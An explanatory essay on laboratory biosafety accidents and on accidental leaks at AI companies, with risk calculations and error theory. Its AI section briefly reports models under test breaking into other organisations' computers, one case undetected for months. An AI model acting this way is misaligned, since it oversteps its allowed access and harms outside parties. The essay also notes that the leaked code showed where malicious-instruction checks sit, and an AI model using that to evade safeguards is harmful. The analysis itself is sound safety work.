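In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox. She did not work with the virus, but her rooms were one floor above a smallpox laboratory. She was ill for about two weeks before doctors recognised the disease, and she died in September. Her mother also caught it and survived. How the virus reached Parker is still unknown. An official inquiry concluded that it had probably travelled through a service duct, but experts disputed this when the university went on trial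 over the accident, and the court acquitted the university.

The 2004 SARS outbreak in Beijing is better documented. SARS is a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, and it had spread to many countries in 2003 before health authorities stopped it. The following spring, two researchers at China's National Institute of Virology caught it. CDC's *SARS Update* (2004) reports that one of them, a graduate student, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse who looked after her, and that the nurse infected five more people. Of the nine cases, seven began outside the institute, and the nurse caused five of those seven.

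The student had travelled long distances by train while ill, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004). Seven hospitals had treated or assessed patients on open wards before anyone suspected SARS. In Beijing, the authorities isolated or quarantined nearly 700 people.

The institute did not know how its two researchers had become infected. *China's Latest SARS Outbreak Has Ended, U.N. Health Agency Says* (2004) reprints WHO's statement of 18 May, which said neither was known to have experimented with live SARS virus. By July there was a likely explanation, given in a text from WHO's regional office that Infection Control Today published as *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004). Staff had treated virus in a BSL-3 laboratory to kill it, then used it in an ordinary laboratory without testing whether the treatment had worked, and all the infected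 workers had used that second laboratory.

Investigators also found antibodies to SARS in two other workers at the institute, who had had a similar illness in February. The virus may therefore have infected people there almost two months before the student fell ill, without anyone noticing. These two workers probably explain why Blacksell and colleagues give 11 cases instead of nine.

A needle prick is easier to deal with than an unnoticed exposure because the worker knows about it at once. The Beijing student believed, as far as anyone knows, that she was working next to dead virus, so she had no reason to report anything and her doctors had no reason to isolate her. SARS, like Ebola, generally leaves time to isolate people before they become infectious, but that time helps only if someone knows about the exposure.

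### Infections that went no further

SARS had already infected two other laboratory workers, one in Singapore in August 2003 and one in Taiwan that December. Neither passed it on. Blacksell and colleagues list 84 exposures for the Singapore case, 74 for the Taiwan case and 747 in Beijing.

Better precautions do not explain the difference. The Singapore student was working on West Nile virus and did not know that SARS virus had contaminated the material. The Taiwanese researcher worked in a BSL-4 laboratory and had cleaned up a spill without adequate protection. He then flew to a conference in Singapore, fell ill around the time of his return, and stayed at home for several days before going to hospital. Luckily, he travelled before his symptoms began. If the spill had happened a few days earlier, he might have been infectious at the conference.

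In 2022, Dutch health authorities detected a poliovirus infection even though no one had fallen ill. They test the sewage around facilities that work with the virus, because infected people shed it in their stool and most never have symptoms. A sample from November contained a type of wild poliovirus that had disappeared from nature. The authorities tested employees at a vaccine plant who had access to that type, and one was infected. The employee isolated until the shedding stopped in January 2023, and the authorities found no spread.

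Sewage monitoring does not depend on a worker noticing an accident or reporting it. But it works only for pathogens that people shed into sewage, and only if the laboratory knows which pathogen to test for, so it would not have helped in Marburg.

### A disputed death in Irkutsk

Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old employee of an anti-plague institute in the Irkutsk region of Siberia, died in hospital on the night of 1–2 October 2026. The media reported that she had caught pneumonic plague at work. This form of plague infects the lungs, spreads through coughing and is usually fatal without prompt treatment. Russian officials now attribute her death to ordinary pneumonia.

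Officials at first described the infection differently. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 200 People Under Observation After Irkutsk Lab Worker Dies From Plague* (2026) quotes the head of the neighbouring republic of Buryatia, who confirmed plague, citing the federal public health agency, Rospotrebnadzor. Irkutsk officials spoke only of a "particularly dangerous infection". Shipilova had reportedly told medical staff that she had broken a test tube of live bacteria. According to Meduza's *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia* (2026), the authorities isolated about 200 of her contacts, and pro-government outlets soon deleted their reports of plague.

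Rospotrebnadzor then gave the cause as pneumonia of unknown origin. Contagion Live's *Russian Lab Worker Dies in Suspected Pneumonic Plague Case* (2026) reports that it had found no microbes connected with Shipilova's work in her samples. On 8 October the regional governor declared the matter closed. Meduza's *Siberian governor announces 'all-clear' following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026) reports that he said there had been no accident at the institute, Shipilova had been vaccinated, and all her contacts were healthy.

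None of this is conclusive. The quarantine shows that officials took plague seriously, but suspicion alone would have justified it. Shipilova's contacts could have stayed healthy even if she had plague, because pneumonic plague usually requires close contact to spread and early antibiotics can prevent it. A negative test would normally be the strongest evidence, but the institute belongs to Rospotrebnadzor, so the agency was in effect investigating itself. Without an independent test, there isn't enough evidence to count her case as a laboratory-acquired infection or to cite it as a false alarm.

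### Why one case may not start an outbreak

Of the six laboratory workers who probably caught SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, only one is known to have infected anybody else. A standard model of disease spread predicts roughly this outcome, even for a disease that had reached several continents the year before.

The model uses R, the average number of people that one infected person infects, and the dispersion, k, which describes how much that number varies from person to person. Nearly everyone infects about R others if k is large, but if k is small, most people infect nobody and a few infect many. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* puts k at 0.16 for SARS. According to the paper, a small k is roughly the share of infected people who cause 80% of new infections, which for SARS would be about one person in six.

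*Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* follows the model that Lloyd-Smith and colleagues set out in 2005 in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*. Each infected person has an infectiousness drawn from a gamma distribution (a skewed curve with a long tail) with mean R and dispersion k. The number of people they infect varies by chance around that value.

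Let q be the probability that a chain of infections starting with one person dies out by itself. If the first person infects nobody, the chain is over. If the first person infects three people, three new chains begin and all three must die out, which has probability q × q × q. Averaging over every possible number of new infections gives

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

The equation always has the solution q = 1. When R is above 1, it also has a smaller solution, which is the correct value of q. When R is 1 or less, every chain eventually dies out, so q is 1.

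A common estimate of R for SARS before control measures is 3. One way to solve the equation is to put q = 0 into the right-hand side, put the result back in, and repeat. With R = 3 and k = 0.16, this gives 0.62, then 0.72, then 0.74, and settles at about 0.76. The first value means that the first person infects nobody in 62% of cases, and the second means that the chain is over by the second round of infections in 72%. So about three in four introductions of SARS would die out, most of them immediately, and one in four would keep growing until somebody intervened.

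The answer depends heavily on k:

| R | k | First person infects nobody | Chain dies out (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 62% | 76% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 27% | 36% |
| 3 | very large | 5% | 6% |
| 1.6 | 0.16 | 68% | 88% |

In *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, the median k for SARS rises to 0.87 when the analysis leaves out the people at the end of each recorded chain. These people seem to have infected nobody, but contact tracers may have missed the people they infected. With k at 0.87 and R still at 3, the chance that a chain dies out falls by half from 0.76. That is probably too pessimistic, since many people at the end of a chain really did infect nobody, but it shows that 0.76 is a rough figure.

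The model also treats R as fixed, but people react to an outbreak in ways that can lower it. The Beijing outbreak went through two rounds of infection outside the institute before quarantine stopped it, and might otherwise have continued. On the other hand, a patient on an open hospital ward probably has more chances to infect people than the average case.

Most introductions die out by chance, so a laboratory can have several escapes without an outbreak, and its staff can mistake this luck for a good safety record or conclude that the pathogen is not very dangerous. If each introduction of SARS has a 0.76 probability of dying out (q = 0.76), there is about a one in four chance that five separate introductions would all die out.

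### How small risks add up

A similar calculation applies to the accidents themselves. If the probability of an infection in one laboratory in one year is p, the probability of getting through that year without one is 1 − p. Over n laboratory-years, the probability of at least one infection is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.2%, a single laboratory could expect to go centuries without an infection, but fifty such laboratories working for ten years (500 laboratory-years) have about a 63% chance of at least one. The formula assumes that infections are independent. Laboratories can differ in how careful they are, because when the risks are small the result depends almost entirely on their average.

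The 0.2% comes from a debate about influenza research. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, announced that his group had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby tried to estimate the danger of such work. They used American select-agent records for 2004 to 2010, which contained four infections in BSL-3 laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They assumed that an infection with a highly transmissible flu virus would have a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely.

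Multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it spreads widely gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Over 500 laboratory-years, the chance of at least one pandemic is between 5% and 39%. Because a flu pandemic could kill many millions of people, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that the American figures had little to do with his laboratory. His staff were vaccinated, wore respirators and worked with the virus in closed cabinets. The laboratory had antiviral drugs and an isolation plan ready in case of an accident. He added that a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. After reducing the risk for each protection, he estimated less than one pandemic in about 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby rejected this figure in a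 published response.

Fouchier's criticism of the data was reasonable. None of the 11 infections in the American records was viral, and four infections are very few to base a rate on. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5% per laboratory-year, so the probability of at least one infection in 500 laboratory-years could be anywhere from 22% to 92%. A laboratory with better precautions than average should also have a lower rate.

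But his own figure depends on multiplying the protections together as if they failed independently, and some mistakes defeat several at once. If everyone believes a vial of live virus is harmless, nobody uses the closed cabinet, wears the respirator or starts the isolation plan. This is probably what happened in Beijing. It also happened in 2014, when a sample contaminated with H5N1 was shipped to an American poultry laboratory. Blacksell and colleagues list that shipment as an escape, though nobody was infected.

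The American rate is therefore the better starting point, even for a laboratory that is probably safer than most. If Fouchier's precautions made an infection a hundred times less likely than the American average, the probability of one over 500 laboratory-years would still be about 1%.

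## Why do trained and careful people cause accidental releases?

Precautions like Fouchier's work only when people carry them out correctly, and even experts sometimes make mistakes. The virologists at Fort Detrick and Hamburg knew what Ebola virus could do to them, but both still accidentally pierced their gloves with a needle. Carelessness does contribute to some accidents. Some staff have ignored rules they knew, and others have trusted a procedure without checking that it worked.

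### Slips, mistakes and violations

The British psychologist James Reason sorted errors by what the person was trying to do. His chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* includes some medical examples. A doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams of a drug but writes 5 has made a slip, because the plan was right but the action went wrong. A doctor who works out the dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake, because they did what they intended but the plan rested on a false belief. A violation is when someone deliberately breaks a rule, usually to save time or effort and without meaning to do harm.

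People still make slips in tasks they have done hundreds of times. They no longer think about each movement, so a distraction at the wrong moment can send a hand to the wrong place. Reason argues that the best people can make the worst errors, partly because they try new techniques and often supervise others while they work. He also warns that a disaster need not have a dramatic cause, since a slip like switching on the kettle instead of the toaster can contribute to a catastrophe in a nuclear power plant.

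### Three needle accidents

In November 2013 a 27-year-old laboratory worker in Boston infected himself with vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine. *Laboratory-Acquired Vaccinia Virus Infection in a Recently Immunized Person* (Hsu, Farland et al., 2015) reports that he had completed general safety training, a course on animal work and individual training on vaccinia, and had received the vaccine ten months earlier. He was working in a safety cabinet with anaesthetised mice, putting virus on their skin and scratching it in with an empty needle. A mouse in the next cage distracted him. When he tried to recap the needle, it went through two layers of gloves and into his left thumb.

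He washed the wound for about ten minutes and reported the accident the same day. Six days later he went to an emergency department with a rash, which the doctors took for an ordinary bacterial infection. The thumb healed after surgeons removed the dead tissue.

The accident was a slip, but the Boston health investigators also found that recapping a needle went against the laboratory's standard procedure. Recapping is risky because it brings the free hand towards the needle's point. If the worker knew the rule, a small violation made the slip possible. The Hamburg virologist was also recapping a needle when she pricked herself.

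A 2017 accident in Basel is a better example of careful work. Dräger, Marx and colleagues (2019), in *Lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus meningitis after needlestick injury*, describe a young scientist who had been infecting mice with a virus that can cause meningitis in people. She disposed of the syringe correctly, but the bin for used needles was too full because someone else had not replaced it, and the needle went into her finger. Dräger and colleagues estimate that she received about a thousandth of a millilitre of fluid. Eleven days later she had meningitis, but she recovered.

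In 2016 a graduate student at Washington University in St. Louis was working alone on a Saturday in a BSL-3 laboratory, injecting a mouse infected with chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause lasting joint pain. According to The Intercept's *Student Infected With Debilitating Virus in Undisclosed Biolab Accident*, the needle grazed her finger through two pairs of gloves after she withdrew it from the mouse. She saw no blood, washed her hands and left without telling anyone, then developed a fever four days later.

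The injury was a slip, but her silence put other people at more risk. Chikungunya virus levels in the blood are highest in the first four days after infection, and a mosquito that bit her then could have passed the virus on. She may have known she had to report the accident, which would make her silence a violation. Or she may have believed she had not been exposed because she did not bleed, which would make it a mistake.

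### Anthrax that staff believed was dead

Staff sometimes handle a live pathogen that they believe is dead, as probably happened with SARS in Beijing. In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta was testing whether a machine that identifies bacteria by their proteins could detect anthrax faster than existing methods. The staff needed to kill the bacteria in a BSL-3 laboratory before taking samples to the machine, which was in a less protected laboratory. They borrowed a method that colleagues had used on a different bacterium, *Brucella*.

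The method soaks the bacteria in acid and other chemicals. It works on *Brucella*, but anthrax bacteria can form spores, which survive much harsher treatment. The scientist assumed the method would work on both, and also misunderstood a phone conversation and checked the test plates for growth after 24 hours instead of 48. The plates showed no growth, so the samples left the BSL-3 laboratory.

The staff discovered the error by luck. The scientist meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser door and put them back in the incubator. A week later, a colleague found anthrax growing on one of them. CDC (2014) concluded that nobody would have discovered the problem if the door had opened.

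Nobody became ill, and live anthrax probably reached very few people, if any. The plate that grew anthrax came from a sample treated with chemicals for ten minutes, while the samples that left the lab had been treated for 24 hours. When CDC later treated 50,000 spores for 24 hours, four colonies grew.

The scientist was trained for BSL-3 work and had done a check, so this was not reckless. But the procedure was new to the laboratory, no senior scientist had approved a written plan, and published papers already recommended filtering out the spores. CDC also found that staff sometimes broke the rules by following colleagues through secure doors without swiping their own cards, which made it harder to work out who had been exposed. *Second probe details more CDC anthrax lab problems* (Stobbe, 2014) reports that a second investigation found expired disinfectants and dangerous germs carried in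 Ziploc bags.

A much larger error of the same kind came to light in May 2015, when a private company found live anthrax spores in a delivery from Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in Utah. Dugway used gamma radiation to kill spores before supplying them to laboratories working on defences against biological attack. *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, counts 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. Some lists of laboratory accidents still give a figure of at least 74.

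Dugway had tested each batch and issued a "death certificate" for it. When staff used a new method to retest the 33 batches still in storage, 17 contained live spores. One weakness of the old test was its small sample. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reports that Dugway tested only 5% of each batch, the smallest share at any of the military's four anthrax laboratories.

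A simple calculation shows why that matters. If a batch contains n live spores, evenly mixed, and a laboratory tests a fraction f of it, the chance that the tested part contains none of them is

(1 − f)^n

A test of 5% of a batch would miss all of ten live spores about 60% of the time. The batch would need to contain about 90 live spores for the chance of missing them all to fall below 1%. The real chance of missing live spores was probably higher, because spores damaged by radiation can take longer to grow than the test allowed. Testing a larger share helps, but proving that a batch was dead would require testing all of it, which would use it up.

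Dugway's staff were therefore relying on a test that could not justify their confidence, but they were not careful either. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) describes "a culture of complacency" going back to at least 2008, and evidence that some staff had manipulated the death certificates. The investigators identified twelve people whom the Army should consider holding accountable. They also concluded that gaps in the science might have led Dugway to ship live anthrax even if everyone had followed the rules.

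The official count of such mistakes was too low. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* reports that the Federal Select Agent Program knew of 10 cases of incompletely killed pathogens between 2003 and 2015, and that GAO found another 11. The program's forms did not require laboratories to identify these cases.

### Broken rules in Taipei

In late 2021 a research assistant at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, caught COVID-19 when Taiwan had gone more than a month without a local case. Genetic sequencing pointed to the BSL-3 laboratory where she worked with infected mice. Mice had bitten her in October and again in November.

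At a COVID-19 lab in Taiwan's science academy, the rules required staff to handle infected mice inside a safety cabinet. According to the Taipei Times (2021), camera footage from 24 November showed a worker handling them outside it, and only one of the three people present took off their protective equipment in the correct order. Nobody senior was watching from the control room. Republic World's *Taiwan's science academy faces penalty for safety lapse* reports that health officials also found staff had worked without N95 masks, double gloves or goggles. The officials fined the academy on 24 December, according to Focus Taiwan's *CECC dishes out fine to COVID-19 lab over safety violations* (2021).

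Staff certainly broke rules, but a violation in Reason's sense requires the person to know the rule. The assistant was still in training, and the academy's president said she seemed not to have had enough, so she may have broken some rules out of ignorance. The laboratory manager is harder to excuse. When the assistant reported the first bite, the manager judged it low-risk, told her to watch her health and did not pass the report on. The assistant did not report the second bite.

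The six accidents support only part of the idea that careful people cause releases:

| Accident | Main error | What else went wrong | Was the work careful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2013 | Slip | Recapping departed from standard procedure | Mostly |
| St. Louis, 2016 | Slip | No report for four days | Apparently, until the injury |
| Basel, 2017 | Overfilled bin | Nobody had replaced it | Yes |
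| CDC, 2014 | Mistake | No approved plan; weak supervision | Partly |
| Dugway, 2004–2015 | Mistake | Ignored warnings; manipulated records | No |
| Academia Sinica, 2021 | Violation | Poor training; manager dismissed a bite | No |

The accidents careful people had were mostly with needles, and each endangered only one person at first. The mistakes at CDC and Dugway sent live anthrax to other laboratories, where people had no reason to protect themselves. Following the borrowed method more carefully would not have helped at CDC, because the method was wrong for anthrax.

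### How much is human error?

By most estimates, human error causes at least two-thirds of laboratory accidents. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) attributes 67% of potential exposures in BSL-3 laboratories to human error in one set of American incident reports and 79% in another.

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* gives a similar figure, 69.3%, for procedural errors. That figure comes from Blacksell and colleagues' review and is poor evidence about high containment, because so many of the infections in the review were with *Salmonella*, a BSL-2 pathogen.

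The consultancy Gryphon Scientific reached the same conclusion by modelling how accidents happen. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* explains that most routes to an infection or release begin with human error, and that people fail more often than machines. In Gryphon's model, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than an exhaust fan was to fail. But there is little data on human error in laboratories. According to Klotz's supplement to his article, Gryphon turned to other sectors to understand it, and much of the available data comes from transport, chemical plants and nuclear power. The claim that people fail more often than machines is plausible, but the ratio of 30 was not measured in laboratories.

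These percentages also depend on how far back an investigator traces the cause. The Basel accident could count as human error by the scientist, human error by whoever neglected the bin, or a fault in the workplace. An investigator who goes back far enough can nearly always trace an accident to a person, since people design the equipment and write the procedures.

The label "human error" can therefore hide a design fault. Collins, in *The human factor in accidents*, describes how tired American pilots kept crashing after landing because they pulled the wheel lever by mistake instead of the wing-flap lever. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis suggested putting a wheel-shaped handle on one lever and a triangular one on the other, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. Telling the pilots to concentrate would have left the levers just as easy to confuse. Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson (2000),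 in *To Err is Human*, make the same argument about hospitals, where blaming one person for an error leaves its causes in place for the next person.

The objection holds for slips, which follow patterns that a designer can often predict. It is less convincing for Dugway's manipulated certificates. Reason (2000) allows for such cases in *Human error*. He cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless, so about 10% were not.

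### Why organisations fail to catch errors

Workers in any laboratory will make slips and mistakes, so it needs several defences. Reason compares these defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move. Harm usually occurs only when the holes in many slices line up. Some holes come from what a worker does on the day, and others have been there for years because of decisions about staffing, equipment or procedures. The model explains how errors get past the defences better than it explains why an organisation leaves the holes open. Sociologists and management researchers have given three main answers to the second question.

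The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however good their operators are. *A discussion on the implementation of the Polar Code* summarises the two conditions as complexity, which lets failures combine in ways nobody expected, and tight coupling, which means one failure leads to another with little time to intervene. Perrow's theory also predicts that extra safety devices can cause new accidents by making the system more complex.

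The needle accidents are too simple for this theory. The CDC accident fits better, since a borrowed method, a misunderstood telephone call and a weak test combined to let the samples out. But it was not tightly coupled, because staff moved samples on three days over a week, and anyone who had asked for proof that the anthrax was dead could have stopped them.

Research on high-reliability organisations began by asking why some dangerous operations have so few accidents. Researchers who studied American nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants found that staff expected things to go wrong and treated a small error as a warning about the whole system. *High-Reliability Health Care* describes workplaces where everyone looks for minor problems and reports them while they are still easy to fix. The theory predicts accidents where managers dismiss small failures or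 repair them one at a time.

The CDC and Academia Sinica both had warnings before their later accidents. In 2006, the same CDC laboratory had sent out live anthrax in DNA samples that it believed were safe. It then wrote new rules for DNA samples, but it had no equivalent rules for the 2014 samples, which contained proteins. At Academia Sinica in Taipei, the manager had a chance to review how staff handled the animals after the first mouse bite, a month before the second. BioEd Online's *Biological research rethink biosafety* argues that the problem is widespread, because laboratories concentrate on meeting formal requirements and treat safety as a distraction from research.

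But investigators who look for a missed warning after an accident will find one in almost any organisation. A fair test would rate laboratories in advance and then compare their accident records. The work also differs, because an aircraft carrier's crew constantly practises the same launches and landings, while researchers often do something for the first time, as the CDC scientist did.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. Because those flights had ended safely, they and their managers came to regard some damage as acceptable. Vaughan's theory predicts that people will depart from the rules many times, and that each departure will seem safer because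 the last one did no harm.

Dugway fits this pattern best. Its leaders did not act on several warnings, including earlier serious incidents, according to Army Times' *Egregious safety failures at Army lab led to anthrax mistakes* (2016). The shipments caused no known illness for more than a decade, which must have made the procedures look sound. The manipulated certificates fit less well, because the people in Vaughan's account thought they were acting properly. At Academia Sinica, two of three people removed their equipment in the wrong order on the same day, which suggests a shared habit, although one day of footage can't show how it began.

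Inspectors missed bad habits at Dugway, although an outsider not used to such habits might notice them. U.S. Army investigators found that inspections were held only every two or three years, and that laboratories prepared extensively for announced inspections and tended to cut back their work with dangerous agents. The inspectors looked at written procedures and cleanliness but did not review how Dugway made its anthrax samples.

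### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank precautions by how little they depend on people behaving perfectly. This ranking, called the hierarchy of controls, puts removing the hazard first, then replacing it with something less dangerous, then building in a physical safeguard. Rules and training rank lower, and protective equipment ranks last.

The strongest control against needle injuries is to avoid the injection, for example by giving an animal a drug in its food. If the experiment needs an injection or a blood sample, the laboratory can use a blunt instrument or a needle that retracts into the syringe after use. It can also change the procedure by anaesthetising animals, forbidding staff to recap needles and keeping an empty needle bin within reach. Gloves are the weakest control because they do nothing to prevent the accident. Needles went through them in Boston, St. Louis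 and the Ebola accidents. For model weights, the equivalent of avoiding the injection is to avoid making unnecessary copies.

The best evidence for safer devices comes from surgery. Parantainen and colleagues combined ten randomised trials in a 2011 Cochrane review and found that blunt needles for stitching reduced holes in surgeons' gloves by about 54%. Evidence on needles with built-in safety features is weaker. An American law passed in 2000 required hospitals to use them, and Phillips, Conaway and Jagger reported in 2012 that injuries from sharp instruments in a group of hospitals fell by about 38% in 2001. Hospitals may also have made other changes, so the devices may not explain the whole fall.

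Neither result comes from animal laboratories, where safety needles would prevent only some accidents. A needle that retracted or locked behind a shield after use would probably have prevented the injuries in Boston, Basel and Hamburg, and perhaps the one in St. Louis. It would not have helped at Porton Down, Vector or Fort Detrick, where the injuries happened while the needle was still in use. The Fort Detrick virologist was using one syringe for several mice, so a needle that retracted after each injection would have required a different procedure.

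The hierarchy also applies to mistakes. After the 2014 accident, CDC planned to require written proof that samples were dead, which is useful but depends on people producing and checking the proof correctly. A filter to remove spores would have been a stronger control. A harmless strain of anthrax would have been stronger still, because the scientist could have made the same mistake without endangering anyone. The laboratory's supervisor had asked for dangerous strains in case harmless ones gave different results, but according to the manufacturer, the machine could not distinguish between strains of the same species.

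## What have AI companies released by accident?

Staff at AI companies also make mistakes and rely on safeguards that don't work. Since 2023, companies have lost control of internal documents, program code, access to unreleased models and, in at least two cases, model weights. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, reported that models being tested had broken into other organisations' computers.

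After an accidental release, a company can cut off access to a model within minutes, but it can't retrieve a file that strangers have copied or undo what a model has already done on someone else's server.

| Incident | What got out | For how long | Who noticed | What the company could recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2020–2023 | Documents | Nearly three years | Outside security firm | Access to the files, but no copies already made |
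| xAI, 2025 | Access to private models | About two months | Outside security firm | All access |
| Anthropic files, March 2026 | Documents | Start unknown | Fortune magazine | Access to the files, but not the news |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Code | About three hours | Outside researcher | The package, but not the copies |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Permanently | The public | Nothing |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights | Permanently | The public | Nothing |
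| Mythos, April 2026 | Access to a restricted model | At least until Bloomberg's report | Bloomberg | Access, but no answers already given |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | A model's actions | 9 to 13 July | Both companies | The model, but not the data it had read |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, 2026 | A model's actions | Undetected for up to seven months | Anthropic | Little |

### Documents and code published by mistake

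In March 2026 Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who knew how to request them. The system the company used to publish its website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and staff seem to have forgotten to do so (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*).

Most of the files were old banners and logos, but they also included plans for a private retreat for chief executives and a draft announcement of Mythos that called it Anthropic's most capable model so far. Fortune told Anthropic about the problem on 26 March, and the company closed the store. It is unclear how long the files had been open or who else had read them. Closing the store could not make Mythos secret again, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model.

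Five days later Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool, which had about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Companies usually give customers a compressed version that is hard for people to read. They keep the original, along with a "source map" that links the two versions and helps programmers find faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* explains that Anthropic included the source map in a release on npm, a public library of software. The map pointed to a full copy of the original code in Anthropic's online storage, where anyone could download it.

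A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed the file on 31 March and posted about it on X. Within hours, people had put copies of the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, an article on the investment website Value the Markets, puts the exposure at about three hours. Anthropic withdrew the release and sent GitHub copyright notices, some of which took down legitimate projects by mistake. By then the code had spread too widely for the company to get it back.

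Programmers disagreed about how much this mattered. Some pointed out that the compressed version had always been available, and anyone patient enough could work through it. But the original also had its developers' comments and the names they had given to each part, which made it far easier to understand. It also revealed unannounced features and where the tool checked for malicious instructions, which could help someone get around those checks. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leak did not include the weights of any Claude model.

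In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published a link for downloading some image-recognition models, but the link accidentally gave access to the whole storage account. The account contained 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages. The security company Wiz found the problem in June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it.

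Outsiders discovered all three of these errors. This is partly a selection effect, because a company that finds its own open folder can close it without telling anyone. Still, staff at three well-funded projects had not noticed errors that outsiders could see.

### The same packaging error again

Anthropic had made a similar mistake in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code included its original source code. The company removed that version and took the code down. According to InfoQ, the 2026 leak was reportedly the third of its kind.

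The CDC laboratory in Atlanta also repeated an error, but the rules it wrote after its 2006 anthrax accident did not cover the kind of sample it sent out in 2014. Anthropic's repeated error is harder to explain, because the product and the type of error were the same both times.

One possible reason is that the 2025 leak did little visible harm. A software company that loses no customers after leaking code could come to trust its procedures, as Dugway apparently did while its anthrax shipments caused no known illness. But this is a guess, because Anthropic has not published a detailed account of what it changed after February 2025. It may instead have added a check that later failed.

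Roy Paz, a security researcher whom Nolan interviewed, thought someone had taken a shortcut past the normal release checks. Anthropic told her that nobody had bypassed them. If someone did skip the checks, the company needs to make them harder to skip. Anthropic's version is in one way more worrying, because it means that even when everyone followed the checks, they could not catch an error the company had already made.

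Anthropic attributed both of its March leaks to "human error", but in both cases forgetting a step was enough to make something public. The website system published files by default, and the tool that Anthropic used to build Claude Code created source maps by default. A designer can predict that someone handling thousands of files will forget a setting on one of them.

The hierarchy of controls suggests that having staff check each release before publication is the weakest remedy, because it depends on someone noticing one extra file among many. A list of the only files allowed in a release is stronger, because the software then leaves out anything not on the list. Keeping the original code in storage that outsiders can't reach is stronger still. The source map would then have pointed to files they couldn't open, although a map that itself contained the code would still have exposed it.

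### Access opened by mistake

Companies have also accidentally let outsiders use models, without giving them any files. In 2025 a developer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a private key on GitHub. The key worked like a password and gave access to at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of xAI's chatbot, Grok. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that the security company GitGuardian had warned the developer on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

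The warning went to the person who had made the mistake and apparently no further. The report of the first mouse bite at Academia Sinica also went no further than the laboratory manager. A company can reduce this problem by automatically sending such warnings to a security team, which can cancel the key without waiting for the developer.

OpenAI had a briefer accident with Codex, its programming tool. According to Value the Markets, a menu meant for employees appeared for some paying customers and let them choose unreleased models, including GPT-5.5. Some developers tried that model before the menu disappeared.

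These accidents were much easier to reverse than the release of Claude Code. The weights stayed on the companies' own machines, so cancelling a key or hiding a menu ended further use. A company can't take back the answers a model has already given, but it should be able to check its logs to see what people asked. When a file leaks, the company usually has no record of what people do with it.

### People who passed material on

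Both well-known leaks of language-model weights began when a company gave copies to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to the files.

At two bytes per weight, the four models took up about 235 gigabytes. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file pass pieces of it to others. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but there was no central copy to delete. That July, Meta let anyone download the successor, Llama 2, so the leak probably hurt Meta less than it would hurt a company that sells access to a secret model.

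The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral sold but had not published. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a copy of an old model with its weights rounded. Mensch did not demand its removal but suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

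In both leaks somebody chose to share the files, so neither was an accident in the way that a needle prick is. The companies' error was to give copies to people they could not supervise. The leaks are therefore better evidence about the danger of distributing weights than about mistakes by careful staff. They also happened when the leading companies were less guarded, and neither model was the most capable of its time.

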